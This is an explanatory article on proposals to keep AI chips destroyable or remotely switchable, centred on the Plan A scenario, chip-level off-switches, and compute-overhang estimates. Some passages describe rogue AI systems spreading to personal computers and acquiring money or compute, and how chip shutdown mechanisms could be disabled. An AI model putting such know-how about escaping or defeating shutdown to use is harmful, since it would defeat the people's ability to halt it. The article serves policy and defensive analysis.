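# Destroying AI hardware as an emergency measure: what a commitment to keep chips destroyable can and cannot do

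## What is a commitment to keep AI hardware destroyable?

A destroyability commitment is a promise to keep AI hardware in a state where an agreed party can destroy or disable it, and to accept that loss if an agreed condition is met. The phrase is a description, not an established name. Such a commitment would let companies and governments build large amounts of AI hardware while keeping a way to take it out of use in an emergency. The most developed version is "mutually assured compute destruction" (MACD), under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's newer AI hardware if a deal between them to slow AI development broke down. It comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project whose central proposal is called Plan A.

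### Why hardware is the usual point of control

"Compute" means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. To train a model, software adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model does well at predicting text or completing practice tasks. The finished numbers are the model's weights. Running a model means feeding a question or a task through those weights to get a result. This also takes chips, and more of them as more people use the model. The weights are a large file, and anyone who obtains it can run the model on other suitable hardware, so destroying a data centre does not necessarily get rid of the models inside it.

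Training frontier models, the most capable AI models, takes large numbers of chips and the electricity and cooling to run them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs roughly $41 billion. He attributes about two-thirds of the cost of a smaller, 200-megawatt training campus to computing equipment. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

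Few companies can supply the chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the text of Plan A, names the main ones in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, while TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China run the fabs, the factories that make them. A government that controls or can pressure these firms can find out where new chips go. Older chips are harder to trace, but most are in very large buildings with the power supply of a small city, and sales records can help locate many of the others. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview, that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI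 progress would be in large data centres. Both figures come from people who favour the plan, and they would be less reliable for a state determined to hide its chips.

Once researchers know a better way to train a model, no government can make them forget it, whereas hardware can still be removed later. Kokotajlo gives this as one reason to slow down research on new methods while letting the amount of hardware grow.

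A commitment to keep chips destroyable is useful only while dangerous AI needs a great deal of compute. That should remain true for some years, but nobody knows how many, since chips and algorithms improve every year. Alexander accepts that a model that now needs a city-sized data centre may one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. He writes that a deal between governments that do not trust each other would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines.

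### Intelligence explosions and the compute overhang

The emergency that most worries the proponents is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress becomes faster and faster. This would lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He thinks it more likely than not that people would lose control of such systems under present conditions. He also fears that whoever did keep control would hold more power than any government should.

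Some people don't expect an intelligence explosion. Even after AI systems had taken over the research, a shortage of compute might hold progress back because the systems would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

Suppose governments agree to prevent an intelligence explosion but still allow data centres to be built. Chips accumulate each year while the rules forbid their most dangerous use. If the agreement then collapses, every competitor starts again with far more hardware than it had at the outset. This accumulated stock is a compute overhang. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, compares the stock to flammable material piled up inside a city while a fire burns outside the gates. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry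 tinder* (2026), he points out that the stock does the most harm if sceptics about intelligence explosions are right. If a lack of chips would have prevented an explosion, a decade of building chips could produce one that would never otherwise have happened.

A destroyability commitment is one way to address the overhang. Governments could have the additional hardware, and any benefits it brings, on the understanding that it would be destroyed if the agreement ended.

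### The three parts: hardware, trigger and lever

A working commitment needs hardware that stays destroyable, a trigger, and a party with both the means and the right to act.

The hardware part of the commitment is a continuing obligation. An owner who fits chips with an off-switch, or puts a data centre within reach of a rival's soldiers, has to keep the switch working or the site exposed for years. The parties must also agree on which hardware is covered. Plan A would apply to compute built after the deal. Each country would also keep an unused reserve of chips in cold storage, about as large as its stock before the deal, which would be exempt from destruction. Davidson observes that fabs have to be destroyable too, because a country could use them to replace lost chips. Eventually the same is true of robots that could build new fabs, so the commitment ends up covering a large share of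 the physical economy.

The trigger is the event or finding that is supposed to lead to destruction. It could be something inspectors can observe, such as a locked gate or a missing shipment of chips, or a judgement, such as that a line of research has become too dangerous to continue. Kokotajlo gives examples of situations that might set off destruction under Plan A, but not a rule that anyone could apply. One side might press on with an intelligence explosion and ignore all protests, or stop letting the other see what its data centres are doing, or the two might fall into a conflict over something else, such as Taiwan.

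*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A has a serious gap. The plan contains a good deal about how each country could destroy the other's compute, but very little about how the two would decide beforehand what to permit and what to forbid. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that alarms American regulators, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they reach a settlement. The critic doubts that either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms. A reply from the plan's side conceded that the proposal has little structure. The group had debated how much to impose, and thought that transparency plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if nations had to "muddle through" case by case. That may be so, but the most developed version of the idea still leaves largely unspecified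 what would trigger destruction.

What the commitment protects against depends on who has the power to destroy the chips. A national regulator that could disable chips inside its own borders could stop a reckless company without giving foreigners any access. But this would not protect other countries from the regulator's own government, which may have decided to join the race. Plan A therefore gives the power to the rival state, so that China could destroy American compute and the United States could destroy Chinese compute. An international body could hold the power instead. Countries would then not have to depend on their main adversary's good sense, but the body's members would have to agree, perhaps within days, on an act that would be enormously expensive for some of them. Plan A has no such global regulator, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched.

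The two-country version becomes more complicated once other countries are involved. If the new data centres are in third countries, the hosts gain leverage of their own, and Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over how much access each country gets. He would want the major powers to have access and North Korea not to. Davidson raises the case of Europe catching up with the leaders. Some European data centres would presumably be within American reach and others within Chinese reach, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy its share.

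### How it differs from a pause, a shutdown and sabotage

A destroyability commitment limits how secure AI developers may make their equipment. Unlike a pause, it can operate while development continues. Plan A discusses a stricter alternative, which it calls Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the version it describes, companies could keep running existing models but could not create new ones. Governments could combine such a ban with destroyable hardware, or adopt either alone.

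Shutting down a single model is a much smaller step than destroying the chips. An operator who finds that a model behaves dangerously can stop running it and leave the chips free for other work. That may be the right response to one faulty system, but it does little to stop a competitor who intends to train a better one on the same machines.

Under a destroyability commitment, the owner of AI hardware accepts beforehand that it can be destroyed and helps to build in the vulnerability. Other proposals don't require the owner's consent. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for states to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, relies on rival states deterring each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, with no agreement between them. Proponents of a destroyability commitment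 hope that the owner's cooperation will make destruction quicker and less bloody. Kokotajlo gives the example of the cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia, near Washington, where he says a Chinese missile strike could easily lead to a world war.

### Plan A

*Plan A* is a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which the race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* describes what the group thinks should happen instead. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

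The deal begins with each country declaring its AI hardware. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, and nearly all the chips go to licensed data centres where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. Training then resumes at a restrained pace. Companies publish what they do in their research and training data centres, including their model designs and safety methods. Data centres that serve customers keep their users' business private, and the weights of the leading models stay secret. The unofficial *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* (2026) quotes the plan's main reason for keeping the weights secret, which is that a covert project (AI development on hardware hidden from the other parties) could use published weights to attempt an intelligence explosion.

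Governments set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, once AI is about as good as the best human experts, and put very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. Compute keeps growing throughout, so fast that the governments ration compute and robots through tradable permits to hold economic growth to about one doubling a year. Kokotajlo wants the additional chips despite the overhang, partly because they would make people richer and partly because they would allow safer designs. If the most trustworthy kind of AI needed ten times as much computing as the alternative, a world with plenty of chips could still run it.

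The plan's fourth principle is to keep progress reversible. If the deal fails, the compute built since the deal would be destroyed, returning each country to roughly the hardware it had before. Chips would need regular "continue" messages from the rival country to run, and new data centres would be located abroad, within the rival's reach.

The authors recommend this plan but do not expect governments to carry it out. They do mean the consequences they describe as predictions of what would follow if governments did. Alexander explains that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while China and everyone else behave as the authors think they really would, including by cheating. The story therefore does not show whether two governments could keep such a deal going through crises and changes of president.

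They put the probability that Plan A, or something like it, will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) acknowledged "tons of uncertainty" the day after Plan A was published. He also wrote that nobody had worked through a competing proposal in nearly as much depth, which is a fair reason to use Plan A as the main example. Kokotajlo has since said that he would change the order of events, with the United States perhaps regulating its own companies before approaching China.

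No government is publicly known to have adopted a destroyability commitment as of early December 2026, although the idea of an AI slowdown has moved closer to mainstream politics. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, rather than governments, made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) examines. A verified agreement between Washington and Beijing was still hypothetical in late October, when *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) described the tools it would require. Some of those tools do not exist yet, and Alexander estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready.

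## How would the chips be destroyed or switched off?

Under Plan A, each country builds its new data centres abroad, where the rival's forces can reach them, and each country's new chips stop working unless the rival keeps authorising them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that one of these methods might be enough, but that different people object to each. Some cannot imagine the United States putting its data centres in Mongolia. Others expect politicians to distrust a technical switch, because somebody might find a way to cheat it, and would prefer a method that soldiers can carry out. The group decided to recommend both.

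Neither arrangement exists yet. Governments today have only the ordinary power to order a data centre to shut down, and in the United States even that power is weaker than most people would assume.

### Data centres in third countries

In the scenario, American companies build in Mongolia, which borders China, and Chinese companies build in Canada, which borders the United States. If the deal collapses, each government can send forces over its own border to take the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck their chips before the soldiers arrive, so that the other side can't use them. Both sides would then have lost their chips without firing missiles at each other's homelands. He hopes this would give two governments close to war a way to step back, but accepts that it could still start a war.

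Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, suggested a milder version of the idea, which was to build AI infrastructure far from population centres so that an attack on it need not endanger a city. An owner could do that while keeping the infrastructure on its own territory and under its own air defences, whereas Plan A takes away both of those advantages as well.

The outcome depends heavily on what the staff do in the last few hours before the rival seizes the site. If they hesitate, the rival captures a working data centre and ends up with more compute than before, the opposite of the deal's purpose. The rival could avoid this problem by bombing the site instead, but that would kill more people, probably including some citizens of the host country.

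The owner may also fight to protect the chips. Davidson, writing for Forethought, describes a government that prepares for its own breach by getting ready to disrupt the rival's military operations, fly in troops to hold its own data centres for as long as possible, and attack the rival's data centres as soon as the rival found out about the breach. The troops might not have to hold out for long, because Davidson estimates from Plan A's figures that by 2040 an intelligence explosion could take as little as a day.

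He suggests banning the United States from keeping any military presence near its data centres, or anywhere near the country that hosts them, and applying the same rule to everyone else. This seems realistic for Mongolia, which is landlocked between Russia and China, so American aircraft would have to cross one of them to get there. Kokotajlo says the group does not insist on particular hosts, but a replacement for Mongolia would need to be within easy reach of China and free of American forces, which rules out Japan, South Korea and the Philippines.

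### The consent of the hosts

A host country would be letting one foreign power build data centres on its soil that another might one day attack. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, said that if she were Canadian she might protest quite a lot. He replied that many governments would welcome the offer because it would give them power. Mongolia, in his view, has no AI industry and may fear being left out of the AI revolution. In return for its land, it could ask for money, a right to see what happens inside the data centres, or ownership of some of them.

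That answer assumes that hosts will consent if they are offered enough. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. He expects hosts to bargain over security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions from the rules, and he expects the same of Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that matter to the supply of chips. A host that earns a large income from a data centre, or owns part of it, also has a strong reason to stop anyone from destroying it, so the more generous Kokotajlo's incentives are, the less the host can be relied on to stand aside.

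Mongolia also has its own plans for AI computing. According to Inside Mongolia, the country signed a memorandum with Blaize, an American-listed chip company, at a United Nations conference in Ulaanbaatar. The memorandum covers AI computing on renewable power, pilot projects and training for local workers. It supports "Sovereign by Design", a government strategy to build domestic capacity so that Mongolia does not rely entirely on foreign suppliers. Foreign data centres might help by bringing in power lines and skilled jobs, but they might equally be seen as the dependence that the strategy is supposed to end. Inside Mongolia rates the country three out of five for AI readiness and describes a clear gap in its infrastructure.

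Filling the gap would take time and a great deal of construction. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2% of US GDP. Plan A would move the American part of this construction to a country that is only starting to develop its own AI infrastructure.

### Continue messages

A rival that controls the continue messages does not need to send soldiers anywhere. To shut the other side down, it stops sending them.

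The owner controls what information reaches its chips, so it could block a command to turn them off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that withholding permission to run is the only reliable way to switch chips off remotely. The chips stop when their permission runs out, even if the owner has cut them off from every outside signal. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that stops a train if the driver lets go.

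The parties would have to decide how long each permission lasts. If it lasts an hour, a broken cable could bring down a large part of a country's economy within hours. James Petrie, who has published several designs for such switches, recommends in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) that permission should last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to restore a lost connection or carry the codes by some other route. But Davidson thinks that a delay of days in stopping a defector could be fatal, and a permission long enough to cover a three-day outage would also give a defector up to three more days of computing. The parties could agree to issue shorter permissions when tension rises, but this would make an accidental shutdown more likely when it would be most dangerous.

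A switch of this kind also gives power to whoever holds it. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses proposals under which American officials, or companies acting for them, could track exported chips and disable them remotely. He calls this "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America" and doubts that other countries would accept it. China has already reacted badly to the suspicion of such a switch. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes a commentary in the *People's Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, which imagined an electric car losing power on a motorway and a remote surgery feed going dark. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded that the company's chips contain no kill switches and that no chip should.

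Plan A is less lopsided, because China would hold a switch over American chips too. That partly answers Kellerman's objection for those two countries, but not for countries such as India or Brazil, whose data centres might depend on the United States or China while they had no switch of their own.

### Off-switches built into the chip

A continue message is useless unless some part of the chip checks for it and stops the chip when it fails to arrive. Petrie's 2025 design spreads this job across thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each block controls a simple but necessary piece of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right place. Authorisation works as follows:

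1. Each block generates a random number.
2. The chip gathers these numbers, and its owner passes them to the authoriser, which under Plan A would be the rival government.
3. The authoriser signs each number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature. If it is genuine, the block increases a stored usage allowance.
5. Every operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its piece of the work and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

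The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a rival that had stopped issuing licences would need only to interrupt the power briefly to end any remaining allowance.

The signatures use public-key cryptography, in which one key creates a signature and a different key checks it. The checking key is part of the chip's circuitry and the signing key never leaves the authoriser, so someone who took the chip apart and read the checking key could not use it to sign a licence.

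The random numbers prevent the owner from saving an old licence and presenting it again. Each licence is valid for one number only, and the block asks for a new number every time. Suppose that a million chips, with a thousand blocks each, need two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 3.65 trillion licences. Petrie's numbers are 128 bits long, which allows roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so the chance that a new number matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie's own figure is ten times higher because of what looks like a slip in the multiplication. It makes no practical difference.)

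Using thousands of blocks makes an attacker's job harder than is usual in computer security, where one successful attack is normally enough. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then do the same to thousands more chips. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie would also mix several designs in the same chip, including one that uses no cryptography, in case somebody finds a flaw in the mathematics.

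The design is persuasive against the opponent Petrie mainly had in mind, a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend. He treats a national government as the more ambitious case. Plan A would face that case from the start, because the state with a motive to remove the switch is the one whose companies design the chips and run the data centres. China would need to be sure that the blocks in an American chip were what the Americans said. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. Both countries would have to let a rival's engineers closely examine their most valuable technology.

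Somebody must also protect the signing keys from theft and loss. A thief could unlock every chip the keys controlled, and losing every copy would leave those chips permanently useless. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for separate batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign anything. Each round of authorisation also sends about ten kilobytes out of the chip, which under Plan A would go to the rival government, and operators of a sealed data centre may fear that secrets could leave by the same route.

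No one can add these blocks to existing chips. That matters less for Plan A than for other schemes, because Plan A would apply only to compute built after the deal. But new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, so if governments signed a deal in 2029 and the design work began then, the first few years of new chips would lack the blocks. Petrie earlier proposed a stopgap in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. He regards it as the fastest option to deploy, but it has a single weak point that a sophisticated attacker could concentrate on.

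### Sealed enclosures

Petrie and three co-authors worked out a more ambitious scheme, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. A manufacturer would seal an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that goes into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor. The design would be open for anyone to inspect.

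Because the processor can examine the work as well as block it, the parties could do more than switch chips on or off. They could limit how much computing goes into any one model, or require a licence only for large training runs. Petrie and colleagues also describe a baseline set of permitted uses that nobody could revoke, such as running a particular approved model with its safeguards in place. A rival could then stop dangerous research without cutting ordinary customers off from the AI services they already had. But the baseline would also reduce the authorities' control. They might approve a model and discover only later what it could do, and mistakes in the baseline rules would be hard to correct because an owner who benefited from a mistake could decline the update.

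The enclosure is the only one of these devices that can permanently destroy a chip. When it detects tampering, it wipes the secret keys inside, and the parties may choose a version that also ruins the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The designers separated this tamper response from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A government that wanted to permanently destroy its rival's chips would therefore still have to reach them physically.

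Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the scheme is feasible. They expect it to take several years, and think early versions may have to compromise on security. They also point out that the scheme cannot permanently bind a country that has its own fabs, because that country could gradually leave by making chips without the enclosure.

### Emergency shutdown by operators and governments

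Companies and governments may need to stop a dangerous system long before any of this hardware is ready. An Anthropic co-founder told the BBC in September 2026 that kill switches may have to become mandatory, according to AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026).

An appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists what an emergency shutdown would involve. The authorities first have to find the hardware running the rogue system, for example by tracing its internet address. They also have to stop the system from spreading, which could mean stricter identity checks at cloud providers, online banks and freelance-work websites, where it might acquire money or computing power. Shutting it off is then fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres. If copies have reached large numbers of personal computers, the researchers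 are not sure that anyone could do it. They mention cutting off parts of the electricity grid, and weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, as subjects for further research. They also want fail-safes in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to limit the damage in the meantime.

The researchers also graded the technology. They gave data-centre controls, such as kill switches and limits on the connections between chips, a high grade, meaning there is no technical obstacle. Thousands of chips cannot work together on one training run without fast connections. The researchers gave mechanisms inside the chips a low grade, which they reserved for ideas without a working prototype.

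In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report from October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American officials could stop a rogue system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state authorities could do it quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the system was running, and the law is uncertain in several respects. Even a successful order to the power company might achieve little, because data centres have backup supplies, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. If the company won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

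All this concerns a government acting inside its own borders. It offers little to a rival, because China, for example, cannot expect an American judge to order a shutdown at its request. It offers nothing if the government has itself decided to join the AI race. But a country that cannot promptly switch off a data centre in its own territory is not well placed to promise that someone else may do so.

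### Why a reversible switch is easier to use and easier to undo

The methods differ most in how long their effects last and in what the owner could do to resist.

| Method | Speed | Reversibility | Cost | Readiness in 2026 | How the owner could resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting in third countries | Depends on how soon forces arrive; slower if the site is defended | None once the chips are wrecked | Very high, since new construction moves abroad | No host is publicly known to have agreed | Defend the site or strike back |
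| Continue messages checked by firmware | When the current permission expires | Full | Low, since it uses existing security hardware | The quickest chip-level option to deploy | Attack the single component that checks for permission |
| Security blocks in the chip | When the usage allowance runs out, perhaps days | Full, unless every signing key is lost | About 0.5% of the chip's area, plus years of design work | Design published, not in production | Disable most blocks on each of many chips |
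| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | When the licence expires | Full, except where tampering ruins the chip | New enclosures and a closely monitored supply chain | Several years of development needed | Risk tampering, or make chips without the enclosure |
| Emergency shutdown | Quick if the operator cooperates, slow through the courts | Full | Lost business while the site is off | Technically ready, legally uncertain in the United States | Refuse, go to court, run on backup power |

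A government can act on weaker evidence if it knows it can reverse the decision. Suppose China sees an unexplained training run in an American data centre and withholds the messages that the chips need to keep running. If the Americans produce a harmless explanation, the chips can be running again the same day, and the companies will have lost some business. If Chinese troops had wrecked the site, the same mistake would have cost tens of billions of dollars and perhaps started a war. The parties can also test a switch on a small number of chips every month to show both of them that it works, whereas testing physical destruction would destroy the chips tested.

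Switched-off chips still exist, so their owner can spend the months of a shutdown trying to make them run without permission, and its companies will press for their return. The rival has to keep refusing permission for as long as the danger lasts, through elections and changes of leader, and if a single government gives in, the whole compute overhang returns at once. Destroying the chips removes the need to keep refusing, although a country could use its surviving fabs to replace them.

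Kokotajlo wants destroying chips to do serious harm to the country that orders it, so that no government does it over a tariff dispute. A government could much more readily use a reversible cut-off in such a dispute. The threat of retaliation should discourage this, since each side could stop the other's chips, but governments do impose sanctions that hurt their own economies.

The best reason to have both methods is that a government could use them in sequence. It would immediately withhold the messages that keep the chips running, then decide whether to destroy the chips while they were idle. Idle chips cannot contribute to an intelligence explosion, and their owner has less to gain from defending them. But Davidson warns that a defector could have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism beforehand. The government would learn this only when the chips kept running, and would then need forces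 close enough to destroy them immediately.

### When Europe has frontier hardware too

With two countries, everyone knows who can destroy whose compute. Davidson's case in which Europe has also caught up is more complicated, because the United States would have to trust China to destroy the European sites near Chinese territory. Worse, he says, China and Europe could start an intelligence explosion together, and the United States would be unable to stop them.

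Europe could instead put each site where both the United States and China could reach it. But few places are close to both, and relying on long-range missiles would bring back the danger of escalation that putting sites abroad was meant to reduce. The United States and China would face the same problem with their own data centres, because Europe would presumably ask to be able to destroy those too.

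Continue messages work wherever the chips are, so they partly solve this problem. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that need a signature from any one of several governments, from a majority of them, or from all of them. If European chips need both an American and a Chinese signature, either country can shut them down by withholding its own. If one signature is enough, both countries must withhold theirs, so the United States again has to trust China.

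Requiring every country's signature protects each country best, but it becomes riskier as more countries join. With ten frontier powers, each one's data centres would depend on the goodwill of the other nine and on their signing equipment continuing to work. A majority rule would be less fragile, but a few countries acting together could then protect a defector by continuing to sign. Signatures also determine only who can switch the chips off, not who can destroy them. The United States could stop every European chip within days by withholding its signature, but it would still need China's help to destroy the chips it couldn't reach.

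## What would the commitment gain if it worked?

If the methods for destroying or switching off chips worked as intended, governments could let AI hardware grow for years, and each country would still have roughly the hardware it had at the start if the deal later collapsed. Supporters also claim that each country would have less to gain from cheating, that building a large stock of chips for safety research would be less dangerous, and that states that distrust each other could accept the deal. All four claims depend on how dangerous the extra chips would otherwise be, which Tom Davidson has tried to quantify.

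### How fast a delayed intelligence explosion would be

Davidson's article for Forethought starts from Plan A's projections. In these, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by 2033. Growth slows from 2034 to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year, but the stock still grows about another 100-fold by 2040, for a total increase of 10,000-fold.

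He combines this with the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. A 10,000-fold increase is four tenfold increases, so an explosion in 2040 would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to about 600. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

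The answer depends heavily on the fivefold figure. Larsen gives the group's best guess as sixfold, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8, and says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

| Speed-up per tenfold rise in compute | Speed-up by 2033 | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Speed-up by 2040 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12 | 30 days | 150 | 2.4 days |
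| 5 | 25 | 15 days | 625 | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 | 10 days | 1,296 | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 | 6 days | 4,096 | 2 hours |

Kokotajlo's illustration, in which a year shrinks to a month by 2033, matches the most cautious row.

All these figures extrapolate far beyond the original estimate. Larsen estimated how much an explosion would slow down if developers had a tenth of the compute. Davidson uses that estimate in reverse, to work out the speed-up from ten times more compute, and applies it four times in succession to reach a stock of chips 10,000 times larger than the one in 2030. The 2033 figures need only two such steps, so they deserve more confidence than those for 2040.

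Compute might also grow more slowly than Plan A assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute stock, apparently measured by its value, at about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow elevenfold in three years instead of a hundredfold, although chips also provide more computing for the money each year. Epoch AI expects each further tenfold increase to add about a year to construction times. In Plan A, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, which might shorten those delays, but that growth rate is itself a bold assumption. Slower compute growth would make the overhang smaller at any given date, but it would also leave fewer chips for the purposes that were supposed to justify building them.

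The danger would be greater than Davidson's figures imply, for two other reasons. Under Plan A, companies publish new techniques and the governments decide which are too dangerous to use, so a defector would have a stock of forbidden methods ready to apply. More companies and countries would also become able to start a very fast explosion through the 2030s, and any of them could defect.

### Time that more chips cannot buy

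Some research steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If an experiment takes a week and the next one needs its result, the two take two weeks. More chips let a project run many experiments in parallel and speed up some of them by splitting the work, but it still can't start the second experiment before learning from the first. To fit a year's progress into a day, the project would have to avoid almost all of these delays at once, with no time to check whether its shortcuts worked.

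A standard formula in computing, Amdahl's law, gives the size of this effect. Let f be the share of the work that more chips cannot speed up, and k the speed-up on everything else. The overall speed-up is then:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Suppose f is 10%. A one-year explosion then contains about 37 days of unavoidable waiting. With Davidson's speed-ups on the rest of the work, it would take 50 days in 2033 instead of 15, and 37 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. If f is only 1%, it would take 18 days in 2033 and about four in 2040. The objection therefore undermines the 2040 figure much more than the 2033 figure. Even a 50-day explosion would be about seven times faster than the one-year original.

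Nobody knows the value of f. Much of the waiting in today's research is for people to think, read and talk to each other, which AI researchers could do faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same total compute as an ordinary laboratory, but with fewer researchers who have much less time. Anyone who expects this company to achieve much less should also expect a laboratory with many fast AI researchers to achieve much more. This is a good reason to think f could become small, but not zero, because some experiments will still take time to run.

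Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the shortage of chips for experiments. Extra chips would relieve that shortage, but they would not shorten the wait for results, which is a separate obstacle.

### Going back to the starting hardware

Destroying the chips built since the deal would slow an intelligence explosion that had already begun. Suppose a country starts one in 2033 that would take 15 days, and its rival destroys the new chips at the end of the third day. If progress is steady, a fifth of the work is done by then. The rest would take nearly ten months on 2030 hardware, instead of 12 days. That would give other governments time to respond and possibly to reach a new agreement.

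In 2040, by the same figures, the explosion would be over on the first day. A three-day response that would be very valuable in 2033 would therefore be worthless in 2040, even with the same equipment. But if a tenth of the work is unavoidable waiting, three days would still be early enough in 2040. The serial-time objection therefore strengthens the case for the commitment, because the waiting gives governments longer to act.

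Destruction would also restore the balance of compute between countries that existed before the deal. Davidson cites Plan A's projection that in 2040, under the deal, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and other countries 45%. The reserves in cold storage would follow the pre-deal shares of 80%, 8% and 12%. Mutual destruction would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the United States' level to a tenth of it.

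### Less to gain from cheating

Without a way to remove the chips, the overhang would give governments two reasons to break the deal. A secret project might reach superintelligence within days and leave its owner stronger than everyone else combined. A government that merely suspected its rival of planning such a project would be tempted to start its own first.

The ability to destroy chips weakens both reasons. A defector that used its declared data centres would expect to lose them, perhaps before it had finished. A government that discovered the cheating could also stop it without joining the race.

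The defector might instead use hidden chips that nobody could destroy, but it would have far fewer of them. Plan A's analysis of covert projects, quoted in the discussion under Larsen's post, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group also worked through a case in which the Chinese Communist Party hides a project under a hydroelectric station, estimating how much electricity the project would need, how it would get smuggled chips to the site and how quickly its AI would then improve.

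Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who fear covert AI projects should fear those of the leading companies even more. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, a leading company with vastly more chips could probably do it in a few months. If progress depends so heavily on compute that the leading companies would need years, a hidden cluster would need much longer. This reasoning holds if both projects use similar methods, but not if the covert project finds a much more efficient method and keeps it secret.

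### More chips for safety research

The commitment is also supposed to let the world build chips that would make AI safer. Today's leading models commonly work through a problem in written words before they answer, a method called chain of thought, and researchers can read those words for signs of trouble. Future models might instead reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read, called neuralese. Companies would presumably adopt neuralese for its efficiency. Kokotajlo wants enough spare compute to stay with readable reasoning even if it takes ten times as much. At Plan A's early growth rate, the world's compute would grow tenfold in about a year and a half.

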